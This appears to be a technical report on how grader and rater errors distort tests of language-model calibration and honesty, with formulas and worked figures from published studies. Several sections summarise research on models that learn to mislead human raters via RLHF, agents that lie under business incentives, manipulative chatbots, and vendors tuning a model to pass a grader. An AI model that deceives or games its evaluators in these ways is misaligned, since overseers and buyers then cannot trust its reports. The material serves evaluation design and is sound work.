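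A vendor may also tune a model to pass. Hanada and Futami tested the effect of adjusting a predictor's confidence to fit faulty labels. They simulated two to four annotators with known error patterns on tabular datasets and used the original labels as the truth. On one dataset, ACSIncome, the adjustment raised the ECE from 6.6 points to between 9.2 and 12.3, depending on the method. Adjusting to labels corrected for the estimated error rates instead lowered it to between 0.8 and 3.0 points. These were conventional classifiers, but a vendor who tunes a language model's stated confidence against the buyer's uncorrected grader runs the same risk.

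The correction, whose formulas are covered in a later section, assumes that f and m are the same at every level of confidence. That is easy to doubt, because a grader may well accept a wrong answer more readily when the model sounds sure of it. For a group of answers with 90% stated confidence and 70% true accuracy, the true gap is 20 points. With m = 20%, the measured gap is 16 points. If m rises to 35% for confident answers, the measured gap falls to 12 points.

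Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors systematically bias AUROC if they correlate with the uncertainty score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Answer length was one cause of such a correlation in their experiments. When software graded answers by their word overlap with the key, length alone seemed competitive with other measures of uncertainty, but it ranked last when LLMs graded the answers. The LLM graders also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. The AUROC result doesn't apply directly to ECE, but it is a good reason to estimate f and m separately for confident and hesitant answers.

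### Wrong answer keys

Most calibration tests use an answer key, and even a perfect grader will mark a right answer wrong if the key is wrong. The opposite mistake is rarer. As *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out, a wrong answer is marked right only if it matches the wrong key. This should seldom happen on open questions with many possible answers, unless the model has learned the same false belief that produced the key. Wrong keys therefore mostly raise f, and they lower scores most on confident answers. When a calibrated model is 95% confident, it scores about 92% if 3% of keys are wrong and about 78% if 18% are wrong.

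For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and the LLM grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers read these answers and attributed 15 to grader error, 13 to mistakes by the third person, and 28 to the question or its key. They estimated the benchmark's error rate at around 3%. The most common faults were ambiguity, such as not specifying driving or flying distance, and contradictions between reputable websites. The estimate assumes that the grader accepted no wrong answers. It also misses any mistake that all three people copied from the same website, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

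Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cleaned the set in *SimpleQA Verified*. Removing duplicates and balancing topics left 1,218 questions. They then dropped 101 because the question was ambiguous or its sources conflicted, and another 44 because the sources did not support the key's number to within 5%. Together these were 12% of the 1,218, four times the original estimate. Part of the difference probably arose because, among similar questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly, and even a well-informed model appears to get a question wrong when the key is faulty. Any buyer who selects hard questions this way will also collect faulty keys.

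Other recent audits of short factual questions found error rates of a few percent. For *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers come from Wikipedia tables, auditors checked 481 questions and found errors in 8 (1.7%), mostly because of ambiguous framing. For *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one researcher checked 50 ordinary questions from TriviaQA, an older trivia set, and found 3 wrong keys and 2 incomplete ones. The answers to all 3 questions with wrong keys had been marked incorrect, which fits the argument that bad keys mainly raise f. The sample is small, though, and 3 in 50 is compatible with any rate from about 2% to 16%.

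Error rates are much higher for expert questions. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) assembled as a very hard test for leading models, has 2,500 questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research and found about 29% wrong or misleading. Reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully. According to an update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, Scale AI, which helped build the exam, put the figure at 18% after its own check.

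In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how such faults affect calibration scores. They approved 668 of the exam's questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, so not all of the 1,143 had wrong answer keys. They then tested eight models on the old and new versions, using a calibration error that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. On the full set, calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for each of the seven models in their results table, with GPT-5.2 going from 45 to 36. On the items where the question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28.

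Wrong keys don't account for all of that fall. The revisions also made some questions clearer, which made the test somewhat easier. The reviewers also used AI models' answers to help find faulty items, so they may have focused their repairs on questions where models disagreed with the key. After the repairs, GPT-5.2 still had a calibration error of 36 on the full set. Some of that error may come from the uncertain items, but its size suggests that the model really was overconfident.

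### Mistakes in applying the key

When the questions are short and the keys are good, LLM graders make few mistakes. The 15 wrongful rejections in the SimpleQA check correspond to an f of about 1.6%, if the answers the grader accepted were all correct. Wei and colleagues also read 300 grades and disagreed with 2. The auditor of the TriviaQA sample agreed with the grader, GPT 5.4, except where the key was incomplete.

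*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a check of 500 grades, of which 286 needed no review because the answer exactly matched the key or a listed alias. Reviewers confirmed 210 of the other 214 and corrected two, which left the expected calibration error of the model's stated confidence at 19.05 points. The grader's mistakes did not affect the verdict, since no plausible contract would accept a gap of 19 points. *ECUAS$_n$* (2026), by contrast, describes LLM grading on TriviaQA as fragile and often faulty, and builds a hand-checked subset instead.

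These figures suggest that m = 20% is too pessimistic for short questions with a key. A more realistic grader might have an m of perhaps 1% and an f of 4.5%, which combines 3% bad keys with 1.6% wrongful rejections. With those rates, the calibrated model from the contract example looks overconfident at all five levels, and its ECE is 2.9 points, just under a 3-point limit.

Long answers are harder to grade. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked 300 claims that automatic graders had already labeled. Among the claims on which the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from one grader, VeriScore, but only 65% of its "unsupported" labels. These percentages measure the precision of each label, so calculating f and m also requires the share of claims that VeriScore labeled supported. If that share were 80%, f would be about 8% and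 m about 16%. If it were 50%, f would be about 27% and m about 4%.

Even short answers can be graded wrongly when they are numbers. SimpleQA's original instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure, so the grader rejected 8,333 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 when the answer key was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to such keys. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

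### Abstentions and confidence in words

A model that replies "I don't know" has made no claim to grade, and *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* leaves such replies out of its ECE. In Haas and colleagues' results, GPT-5 attempted 95% of the questions and Claude Opus 4 attempted 36%, so an ECE for each would cover very different shares of the test. A buyer should ask for the share of questions attempted alongside the ECE. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) instead uses a score that penalizes wrong guesses, which gives models a reason to abstain when they don't know the answer.

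If the grader marks abstentions as wrong answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) usually falls. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that models almost always state a confidence near zero when they decline to answer. An answer with 0% confidence that the grader marks wrong has no gap between confidence and accuracy. Adding 100 of these to 200 real attempts with an ECE of 10 points lowers the overall ECE to 6.7 points.

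Hedged replies fall between an answer and an abstention. Haas and colleagues graded each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. These included soft refusals and claims that the information doesn't exist. Under their revised rules, a reply that lists several candidate answers counts as an attempt only if it commits to one.

When a model expresses confidence in words, the grader must also convert them into a number. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time when it writes "probably". A grader who reads that word as 80% will find the model overconfident, and one who reads it as 70% will find it underconfident. Random misreadings can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. Suppose such a model uses two phrases equally often, one meaning 70% and the other 90%, and the grader confuses them one time in ten. The answers filed under 90% will be right 88% of the time,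 and those filed under 70% will be right 72% of the time. This produces an ECE of 2 points even if the grader judges every answer correctly. Asking the model for a percentage avoids the problem, but then the buyer has tested the percentages rather than the phrases users will normally read.

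## How often do human raters misjudge honesty?

The worked examples above use a grader with a false-alarm rate of 2% and a miss rate of 20%. Most people researchers have tested do worse, and some do little better than chance. Their error rates depend mainly on whether they can check the answer and how good the model is at sounding right.

### Factory inspectors

In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, See, Drury and colleagues report that people make, at best, about one error in 1,000 inspections, and only on very simple accept-or-reject tasks. On more complex tasks the usual error rate is 20% to 30%, and misses are much more common than false alarms. Even with liquid penetrant testing, one of the most sensitive ways to find surface cracks, inspectors detect only about half of the flaws.

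An inspector has to find a possible defect and then decide whether it is bad enough to reject, and people are worse at finding defects than at judging them. A rater reading a long answer has the same two tasks, since one false sentence may be among thirty true ones. See and colleagues also describe a trade-off in inspection time, where too little leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms.

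### The rater's threshold

Signal-detection theory explains why the two errors tend to move in opposite directions. It assumes that each answer arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the rater flags the answer if suspicion exceeds a threshold, t. Dishonest answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. If both follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, measures how well the rater can tell them apart. This distance is d′, and the error rates are

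$$a = 1 - \Phi(t), \qquad b = \Phi(t - d')$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The example grader has a d′ of 2.9 and a threshold of 2.05. By becoming more suspicious, this rater could halve the miss rate to 10%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to 5.3%. Only a larger d′ lowers both, and telling raters to be stricter doesn't provide one.

The threshold also depends on how common the rater expects dishonesty to be. A rater who wants as many correct labels as possible should set it at

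$$t = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

which rises as dishonest answers become rarer. For the example grader's d′, the formula gives these error rates:

| Share of answers that are dishonest | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 4% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 56% |

Real raters probably shift less than this, since they don't know p and may consider a miss worse than a false alarm. The lability score in *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* allows for such partial adjustment. But people do miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images. They missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did.

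A buyer can set the wrong limit by measuring a rater on a validation set with too many dishonest answers. Suppose the set is half dishonest and the rater in the table scores a = b = 7.4% on it. The buyer then expects about 25 flags in 300 answers from the 1% model and 32 from the 4% model, and sets the limit at 28. In the real test the rater sees few dishonest answers and becomes less suspicious, so the 4% model gets only about 9 flags and both models pass almost every time.

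### Judging whether a speaker is lying

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 people who judged lies and truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They mistook 53% of lies for truths (misses) and 39% of truths for lies (false alarms).

With those rates, the slope 1 − a − b is only 0.08. The 1% and 4% models in the running example would have apparent rates of 39.1% and 39.3%, and the buyer would need about 450,000 graded answers to tell them apart with both risks at 5%.

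Raters probably lose little accuracy by working from a transcript, without a face or voice to judge. Bond and DePaulo found that people judged lies they could hear better than lies they could only see, so facial cues seem to help little. Access to evidence probably matters more. In a typical lie-detection study, someone describes their own opinions or experiences and the judge has nothing to look up, whereas a rater can often compare a model's factual claim with a source. The subject matter also affects how easy it is to detect lies from the words alone. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) cites work on automated detection in which accuracy was only slightly above chance for hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but nearly 80% for real trials. The 54% figure is therefore a reasonable guess for a rater who has only the transcript, but too pessimistic for one with sources and time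 to read them.

### Raters facing a trained model

In the best-known study of people grading a model that had learned to please graders, sources and a little time were not enough for raters to judge answers reliably. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which paid raters judged small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, usually with a second model doing the rating in their place.

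In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. The raters saw the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers hired 45 people through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. After a trial round of ten items each, they kept 35, dropping those with low accuracy, especially any who simply agreed with the model. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write tests and run the code. The researchers kept 10 of 20 students, all experienced in Python.

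The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and paid raters more for correct verdicts. For the passages, they tried two training rewards. A task-specific reward imitated people's judgments of arguments about such questions, and a general one came from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

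| Task and reward | Rater error, before and after training | Miss rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The paper calls the misses in the last column false positives because it counts an approved output as a positive. The raters were judging correctness rather than honesty. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up less accurate than random guessing.

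The totals also give a rough false-alarm rate. With the general reward, about 52% of the answers were correct before training and 50% after, so false alarms must have fallen from around 35% to 26% as misses rose. The raters had become more trusting, but that alone doesn't explain the result. The slope 1 − a − b also fell, from about 0.18 to 0.04, which means that after training they could barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

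Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the setting, made more errors after the model was trained. Laziness doesn't explain the increase, because the raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. The trained model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves halfway through. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater wrote. One program passed four tests written by a rater but only 27% of the tests in the benchmark.

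Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and reported serious faults in the training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts). The software had cut the passages so short that in 86% to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer, and the reward models never saw the passage. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but has little chance of learning to be right. When they reran the general-reward setting with full passages, a newer model and revised prompts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, to imitate real human evaluation. The critics did not repeat the human study.

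The critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading, and the effect is probably inflated. But the raters did see the passages, and their error rates on the outputs they judged are still valid. Even before RLHF, their error rate on passages was about 40%. About half of the answers they saw were wrong, so they didn't face the added difficulty of finding rare defects.

### People judging LLM deception since 2024

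*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) later tested deception directly. Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two copies of GPT-4.1, one of which was allowed to lie about a fictional crime. They picked the liar in 235 of 415 sessions, or 56.6%, close to the old figure for human speakers. Players who made a direct accusation did worse than the rest (51% against 60%), perhaps because they had already made up their minds. A simple statistical classifier that looked only at style reached 75.6%. The lying copy hedged more and was about three times as likely to answer a question with another question, but players seem to have ignored this. The result may be specific to one model and one prompt, but it shows that text can contain usable clues that untrained readers miss.

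People who aren't looking for deception notice even less. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a presentation. At ten planned points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or a biased comparison. Participants could flag any message, but 80% flagged none of the ten. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), most participants rated manipulative assistants as helpful. In the financial tasks, between 13% and 29% mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked.

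Two of the *AI Watchdog* researchers did far better on a sample of the same messages. They worked from a codebook and didn't know which messages were supposed to be manipulative. Each flagged 45 of 51 manipulative messages and 2 of 99 neutral ones, a miss rate of 12% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. They had helped design the study, so an ordinary hired rater would probably do less well. Because the sample had only 99 neutral messages, their true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

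The table applies the earlier sample-size formula to the running example at these error rates, with both risks at 5%. It treats wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' study as if they were dishonest.

| Raters | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers with a codebook, *AI Watchdog* | 12% | 2% | about 630 |
| Passages before training, Wen and colleagues | 47% | about 35% | about 90,000 |
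| Passages after training (general reward), Wen and colleagues | 70% | about 26% | over 1 million |
| Judges of human speakers, Bond and DePaulo | 53% | 39% | about 450,000 |

Only the first row describes a test that a buyer could afford.

### What improves a rater

The gap between the first row and the others suggests that a written definition, undivided attention and short items help a great deal. No experiment here changed those conditions one at a time, however, and the measured effects of single aids are mostly small:

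| Aid | Comparison | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing on manipulative tactics, *AI Watchdog* | 3.7% of manipulative messages flagged | 10.0% to 10.7% (not significant) |
| Asking the maximum of eight questions, Candussio and colleagues | 56.6% correct (all players) | 56.4% |
| One AI adviser, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 51.3% correct | 48.8% |
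| Debate between two AIs, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% correct | 57.6% |

Access to evidence ought to help most, but people often fail to use it. In *AI Watchdog*, the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its rival. Both listings were linked, yet half of the participants without any aid chose the hotel it praised, compared with 13% of those who saw a brief warning at that moment. The warnings changed people's choices but didn't increase flagging, so they didn't make people better at labeling messages. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters who could run the code made fewer errors than those who could only read a passage, but they also had more than three times as much time.

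It is hard to make up for a lack of training by selecting better raters. In years of experiments with more than 1,000 airport screeners, no test or group of tests explained more than 4% of the differences in accuracy at searching baggage, according to See and colleagues. A buyer should therefore test raters on the actual grading task. See and colleagues also recommend clear accept-or-reject criteria, training on the particular defect, and no more than two hours of continuous inspection.

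AI advice has mixed effects. Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) judged deception with the help of either an accurate or a poor AI model. Their AUROC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.76 with the accurate model and 0.57 with the poor one. The accurate model scored 0.90 alone, so people made its judgments less accurate by overruling it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found that people working with an LLM were less accurate than the LLM alone.

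Debate gives the rater an argument for each side. Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technological topics, and recruited participants so that about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Accuracy in the debate group rose significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but that group had started well below the group with a single adviser. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which is too few to show that the two final accuracies really differ. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, found a smaller gain of 6.9% from debate and a loss of 1.3% from a single adviser.

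Raters' own confidence can also help show which judgments to trust. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with at least 85% confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the judgments remained. In an acceptance test, the buyer can't simply drop the answers that raters judged with less confidence, since those may be the most likely to be dishonest. Someone with more time should review them. The rater's confidence is a safer guide than the model's. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) showed annotators pairs of deceptive answers. In 78% of pairs, the annotators said they would sooner follow the answer that the model had rated as easier to defend.

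Known test items are dishonest answers that the buyer plants among the model's real answers. They let the buyer measure a rater's miss rate during the test, and they make dishonesty less rare. Nobody appears to have measured their effect on people who grade LLM honesty. By the threshold formula, adding 30 planted items to 300 answers from the 4% model would lower the example rater's miss rate from 36% to 22% and raise the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1.7%. The buyer must leave the planted items out of the count that decides whether the model passes.

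### Expert labels as the truth

Buyers usually measure a grader's errors against expert labels, but experts also disagree about what is deceptive. For *DECOR* (2026), two specialists in LLM deception labeled 600 model responses, using a protocol that defined deception as inventing facts, omitting material risks or being deliberately vague. They agreed on about 92% of the responses overall, but on 97% of those about the economy and only 78% of those about education. When two experts disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them is wrong, so their error rates average at least 4% overall and 11% on education. The averages are higher if both experts sometimes mislabeled the same response.

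Errors of this size can make a perfect grader look inaccurate. Suppose an expert misses 12% of dishonest answers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, as the *AI Watchdog* researchers did. Given 1,000 answers, of which 20 are dishonest, the expert will mark about 37 as dishonest, but about 20 of those will be honest. A perfect grader will pass those 20 and so appear to have a miss rate of 53%. If half of the 1,000 answers are dishonest instead, the expert will pass 60 of them as honest. The perfect grader will flag those 60 and so appear to have a false-alarm rate of 11%.

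The expert and the perfect grader disagree on only about 22 of the 1,000 answers in the first example, so the buyer can have someone recheck those slowly, with sources and without knowing which label came from whom. The SimpleQA researchers did something similar with the answers their grader had rejected. Rechecking these disagreements won't find answers that the expert and the grader both got wrong, so the buyer should also include items whose correct label is known from how they were made. Those need checking too, because a model told to write a deceptive answer doesn't always produce one. Each *AI Watchdog* researcher found no manipulation in 6 of the 51 messages scripted to contain it, and some of those 6 may have been harmless.

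## How often do LLM graders misjudge honesty, and what does an agreement score show?

A buyer who can't pay experts to read every answer will probably use a language model as the grader. In four published checks on honesty and deception, the LLM graders that the researchers relied on disagreed with human labels on 7% to 14% of items. An acceptance test needs separate rates for false alarms and misses, because the two errors have different effects on which AI systems pass. Most studies report only a score that combines them.

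### How a test identifies a lie

To tell a lie from a mistake, honesty tests first try to establish what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built 1,500 test items, each around a factual proposition whose truth they knew, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Each item has three steps:

1. The tester asks the model about the proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, two indirect questions check that the answers hold together. Consistent answers count as the model's belief.
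2. In a separate conversation, a prompt puts the model under pressure to say something else. In one item, the model plays a communications officer who must protect a client's reputation, and a member of the public asks whether the client committed voter fraud.
3. An LLM grader reads each reply and records what it asserts about the proposition, if anything. Ordinary software then compares the belief with the statement made under pressure and counts a contradiction as a lie.

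The grader never decides whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues considered having the grader compare the model's statements with its beliefs directly, but found this unreliable. MASK doesn't count a reply as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief on the item. It doesn't measure lies of omission, so a buyer who counts concealment as dishonesty needs a different test.

The grader can misjudge any reply it reads. It misses a lie if it mistakes a firm denial for an evasion, and it can make an honest statement look like a contradiction if it misreads a neutral answer. Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public re-implementation, makes about nine language model calls per item, including calls to both the tested model and the graders. The surrounding software can also cause errors. Until a fix in March 2026, this version treated an unclear answer to a consistency question as a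 contradiction, which could disqualify the item and leave a lie uncounted.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test that first confirms the model knows the right answer, then grades a whole dialogue. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, the model plays a customer-service agent. In one case, the company owes a customer a refund to their card. The model reads the policy and the customer's record, then answers a neutral question about what the company owes. The dialogue counts only if that answer is right. The model then receives a private business objective that favors keeping the money and talks to a simulated customer for up to ten turns.

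In the final step, GPT-5.1 reads the dialogue and fills in twelve fields, including whether the agent made a false claim and, if so, what it wrote. Software counts a lie only if the quoted text matches something the agent wrote. This rule guards against invented quotations, but it can also cause missed lies, because the software records "no lie" whenever the grader's output is malformed.

The knowledge check covers only what the company owes. The grader also counts other false claims as lies, such as invented fees or deadlines, which the model may believe. In about a third of the dialogues with a lie under business pressure alone, the agent mentioned the owed remedy at some point. Leaving those dialogues out lowers the average lie rate from 21.9% to 14.7%. A contract with a numerical limit would have to specify which rate the limit applies to.

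### What agreement and kappa measure

To validate their graders, Ren and colleagues took 150 items from across the models and item types, did each grading step by hand, and worked out which items were lies. The automatic result matched theirs 86.4% of the time. With 150 items, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 80% to 91%.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report a similar check on DolusChat, a set of 65,000 scenarios. In each, the model's instructions contain an awkward fact, such as a data breach, and a user asks a question that should lead the model to disclose it. GPT-4o labels the model's reply deceptive, truthful or ambiguous. Its labels matched human labels on 86% of 50 items (95% interval 76% to 94%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72.

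Cohen's kappa adjusts agreement for chance. Write A for the observed agreement, h for the share of items that the human labels deceptive, and g for the share that the grader labels deceptive. If the two labeled independently at those rates, they would agree on a share E of the items:

$$E = hg + (1-h)(1-g), \qquad \kappa = \frac{A - E}{1 - E}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It exposes a grader that labels everything honest, which would agree with 98% of the reference labels if 2% of answers were dishonest but would have a kappa of 0. It doesn't reveal which kind of error a grader makes. Suppose two graders each label the same 100 answers, half of them deceptive:

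| Reference label | Lenient grader flags | Lenient grader passes | Strict grader flags | Strict grader passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deceptive answers | 36 | 14 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 honest answers | 0 | 50 | 14 | 36 |

Both graders agree with the reference on 86 answers and have a kappa of 0.72. The lenient grader flags no honest answers (a = 0) but misses 28% of lies (b = 28%). Under the plan (300, 6), it would pass the 1% model 99% of the time and the 4% model 24% of the time. The strict grader misses no lies (b = 0), but because it flags 28% of honest answers (a = 28%), it would flag an average of 84 answers out of 300 from a model that never lies, so no model would pass.

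When exactly half of the items are deceptive, kappa equals 1 − a − b, the slope from the apparent-rate formula. Kappa then gives the sum of the two error rates, a and b, but not the size of each. The DolusChat scores fit a roughly balanced set, since an agreement of 86% and a kappa of 0.72 require chance agreement, E, to be 50%. If the set is balanced, and leaving aside the ambiguous category, GPT-4o's two error rates add up to about 28%.

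MASK's 86.4% agreement score is even less informative. The ten models that Ren and colleagues list lied on 43% of items on average. If the validation sample had the same share of lies, the grader's false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 24%, and its miss rate anywhere from 0 to 31%.

### The error rates behind an entry rule for graders

KnownLieBench's developers set a minimum standard for graders. Two people labeled 30 development dialogues and 30 held-out dialogues and settled their disagreements. A grader qualified if its kappa was at least 0.70 and its "false-positive rate" was at most 15% on both sets.

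That second number isn't a false-alarm rate. The benchmark's "FP" is the share of the grader's lie labels that the human consensus rejected, which is one minus precision. These sets contained few honest dialogues, so a low "FP" can hide a high false-alarm rate. The scores of all five candidate graders fit 42 lies and 18 honest dialogues, which makes it possible to work out both error rates. They are averages over three grading runs:

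| Grader | Agreement | "FP" | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.0% | 2.4% | 6% | 5% | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.8% | 9.3% | 24% | 0% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.7% | 2.6% | 6% | 10% | no |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 15% | no |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.9% | 11.0% | 28% | 4% | no |

GPT-5.1, the benchmark's grader, wrongly flagged 4 of the 18 honest dialogues in two runs and 5 in the third. The rule would have allowed an even higher rate of false flags. For example, on a set with 21 lies and 9 honest dialogues, a grader that caught every lie and wrongly flagged 3 of the 9 honest dialogues would have a kappa of 0.74 and an "FP" of 12.5% (3 of its 24 flags).

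The rule may have led to the wrong grader for an acceptance test. At the error rates in the table, distinguishing the 1% model from the 4% model with both risks at 5% would take about 4,000 answers graded by GPT-5.1, but about 310 graded by DeepSeek Chat, which the rule excluded. DeepSeek's advantage is uncertain because a grader with no false alarms in 18 honest dialogues could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%. The rule was reasonable for a benchmark in which lies are common, but a buyer who expects dishonesty to be rare needs a validation set of mostly honest answers.

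GPT-5.1 flagged far fewer dialogues in KnownLieBench's control, where the agent has no incentive to lie. Across the 16 models with published control results, it reported lies in 0.7% of dialogues on average and at most 2.1% for any one model. Some of those flags may be real lies, so its average false-alarm rate in the control can't be much above 0.7%. The gap between that and 24% is too wide to be chance. The validation dialogues were probably harder, since they included cases in which the agent was right to refuse the customer. A buyer can easily repeat this check by running the grader on prompts that give the model no reason to lie, but the result gives an upper limit on false alarms only for easy prompts.

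The choice of grader also changed the measured lie rates. When the researchers regraded stored dialogues from three models, the lie rates measured by the other four graders differed from GPT-5.1's by an average of 3.4 to 6.8 percentage points, and by as much as 20 points for one combination of model and conditions. These averages are all larger than the 3-point gap between the good and bad models in the running example.

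### The same grader when deception is rare

Asad and colleagues used GPT-5 nano as their grader. It was given the question, the tested model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer, and classified each response as deceptive or not. Separately, 22 students judged responses from the same experiments, and the researchers kept 231 items after removing unclear ones. When the grader called a response deceptive, the students agreed 94.4% of the time. The grader caught 88.9% of the responses that the students called deceptive and missed 11.1%. It cleared 88.6% of those they called non-deceptive and flagged the other 11.4%.

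The miss rate b is therefore about 11%, and so is the false-alarm rate a. The following counts reproduce the published percentages:

| Human label | Grader flags | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| 153 deceptive | 136 | 17 |
| 70 non-deceptive | 8 | 62 |

A precision of 94% sounds good enough for a contract, but it depends on the mix of items. About two thirds of these responses were deceptive, so the grader had few honest ones to flag by mistake. Precision is the share of flags that are right:

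$$\text{precision} = \frac{(1-b)\,p}{(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p)}$$

In 1,000 answers from a model with a 2% dishonesty rate, this grader would catch about 18 of the 20 dishonest answers and wrongly flag about 112 of the 980 honest ones. It would flag 13% of all answers, and only about one flag in seven would be right. The table shows how its scores change with the share of deceptive answers while a and b stay fixed:

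| Share of answers that are deceptive | Share flagged | Precision | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 65% | 94% | 89% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 27% | 66% | 89% | 0.69 |
| 4% | 15% | 24% | 89% | 0.34 |
| 2% | 13% | 14% | 89% | 0.21 |
| 1% | 12% | 7% | 89% | 0.12 |

Agreement stays the same because a and b happen to be almost equal. Kappa falls as precision falls, so kappas from two studies can be compared only if deception was about equally common in both. A buyer using this grader in the running example would need about 2,300 answers, compared with 261 for a perfect grader.

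Its 11% false-alarm rate is based on 8 false alarms among 70 honest responses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 21%. Some of the 8 may also come from a difference in definitions. Students were instructed to call a response deceptive if it left the reader with a misleading impression, without inferring intent, whereas the grader was instructed to require evidence of a deliberate attempt to mislead. An honest error that misleads the reader could therefore count as deceptive for a student but not for the grader, even if neither made a mistake. This would inflate the misses more than the false alarms.

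Studies that publish precision and recall (the share of deceptive answers caught, 1 − b) are still more useful than those that publish only an agreement score. OpenAI published both for its GPT-5 deception monitor, which the next section uses as an example. To calculate a from precision and recall, the buyer also needs the share of answers that the grader flagged.

### Lenient and strict graders

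LLM graders can be far more lenient than the ones described so far. *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from the research group AICET at the National University of Singapore, reports a test in which 14 language models graded feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty student programs. The graders recognized more than 96% of valid feedback but caught less than 25% of invalid feedback. Counting invalid feedback as the defect, they had a false-alarm rate below 4% and a miss rate above 75%. Their overall accuracy still looked high because most of the feedback was valid.

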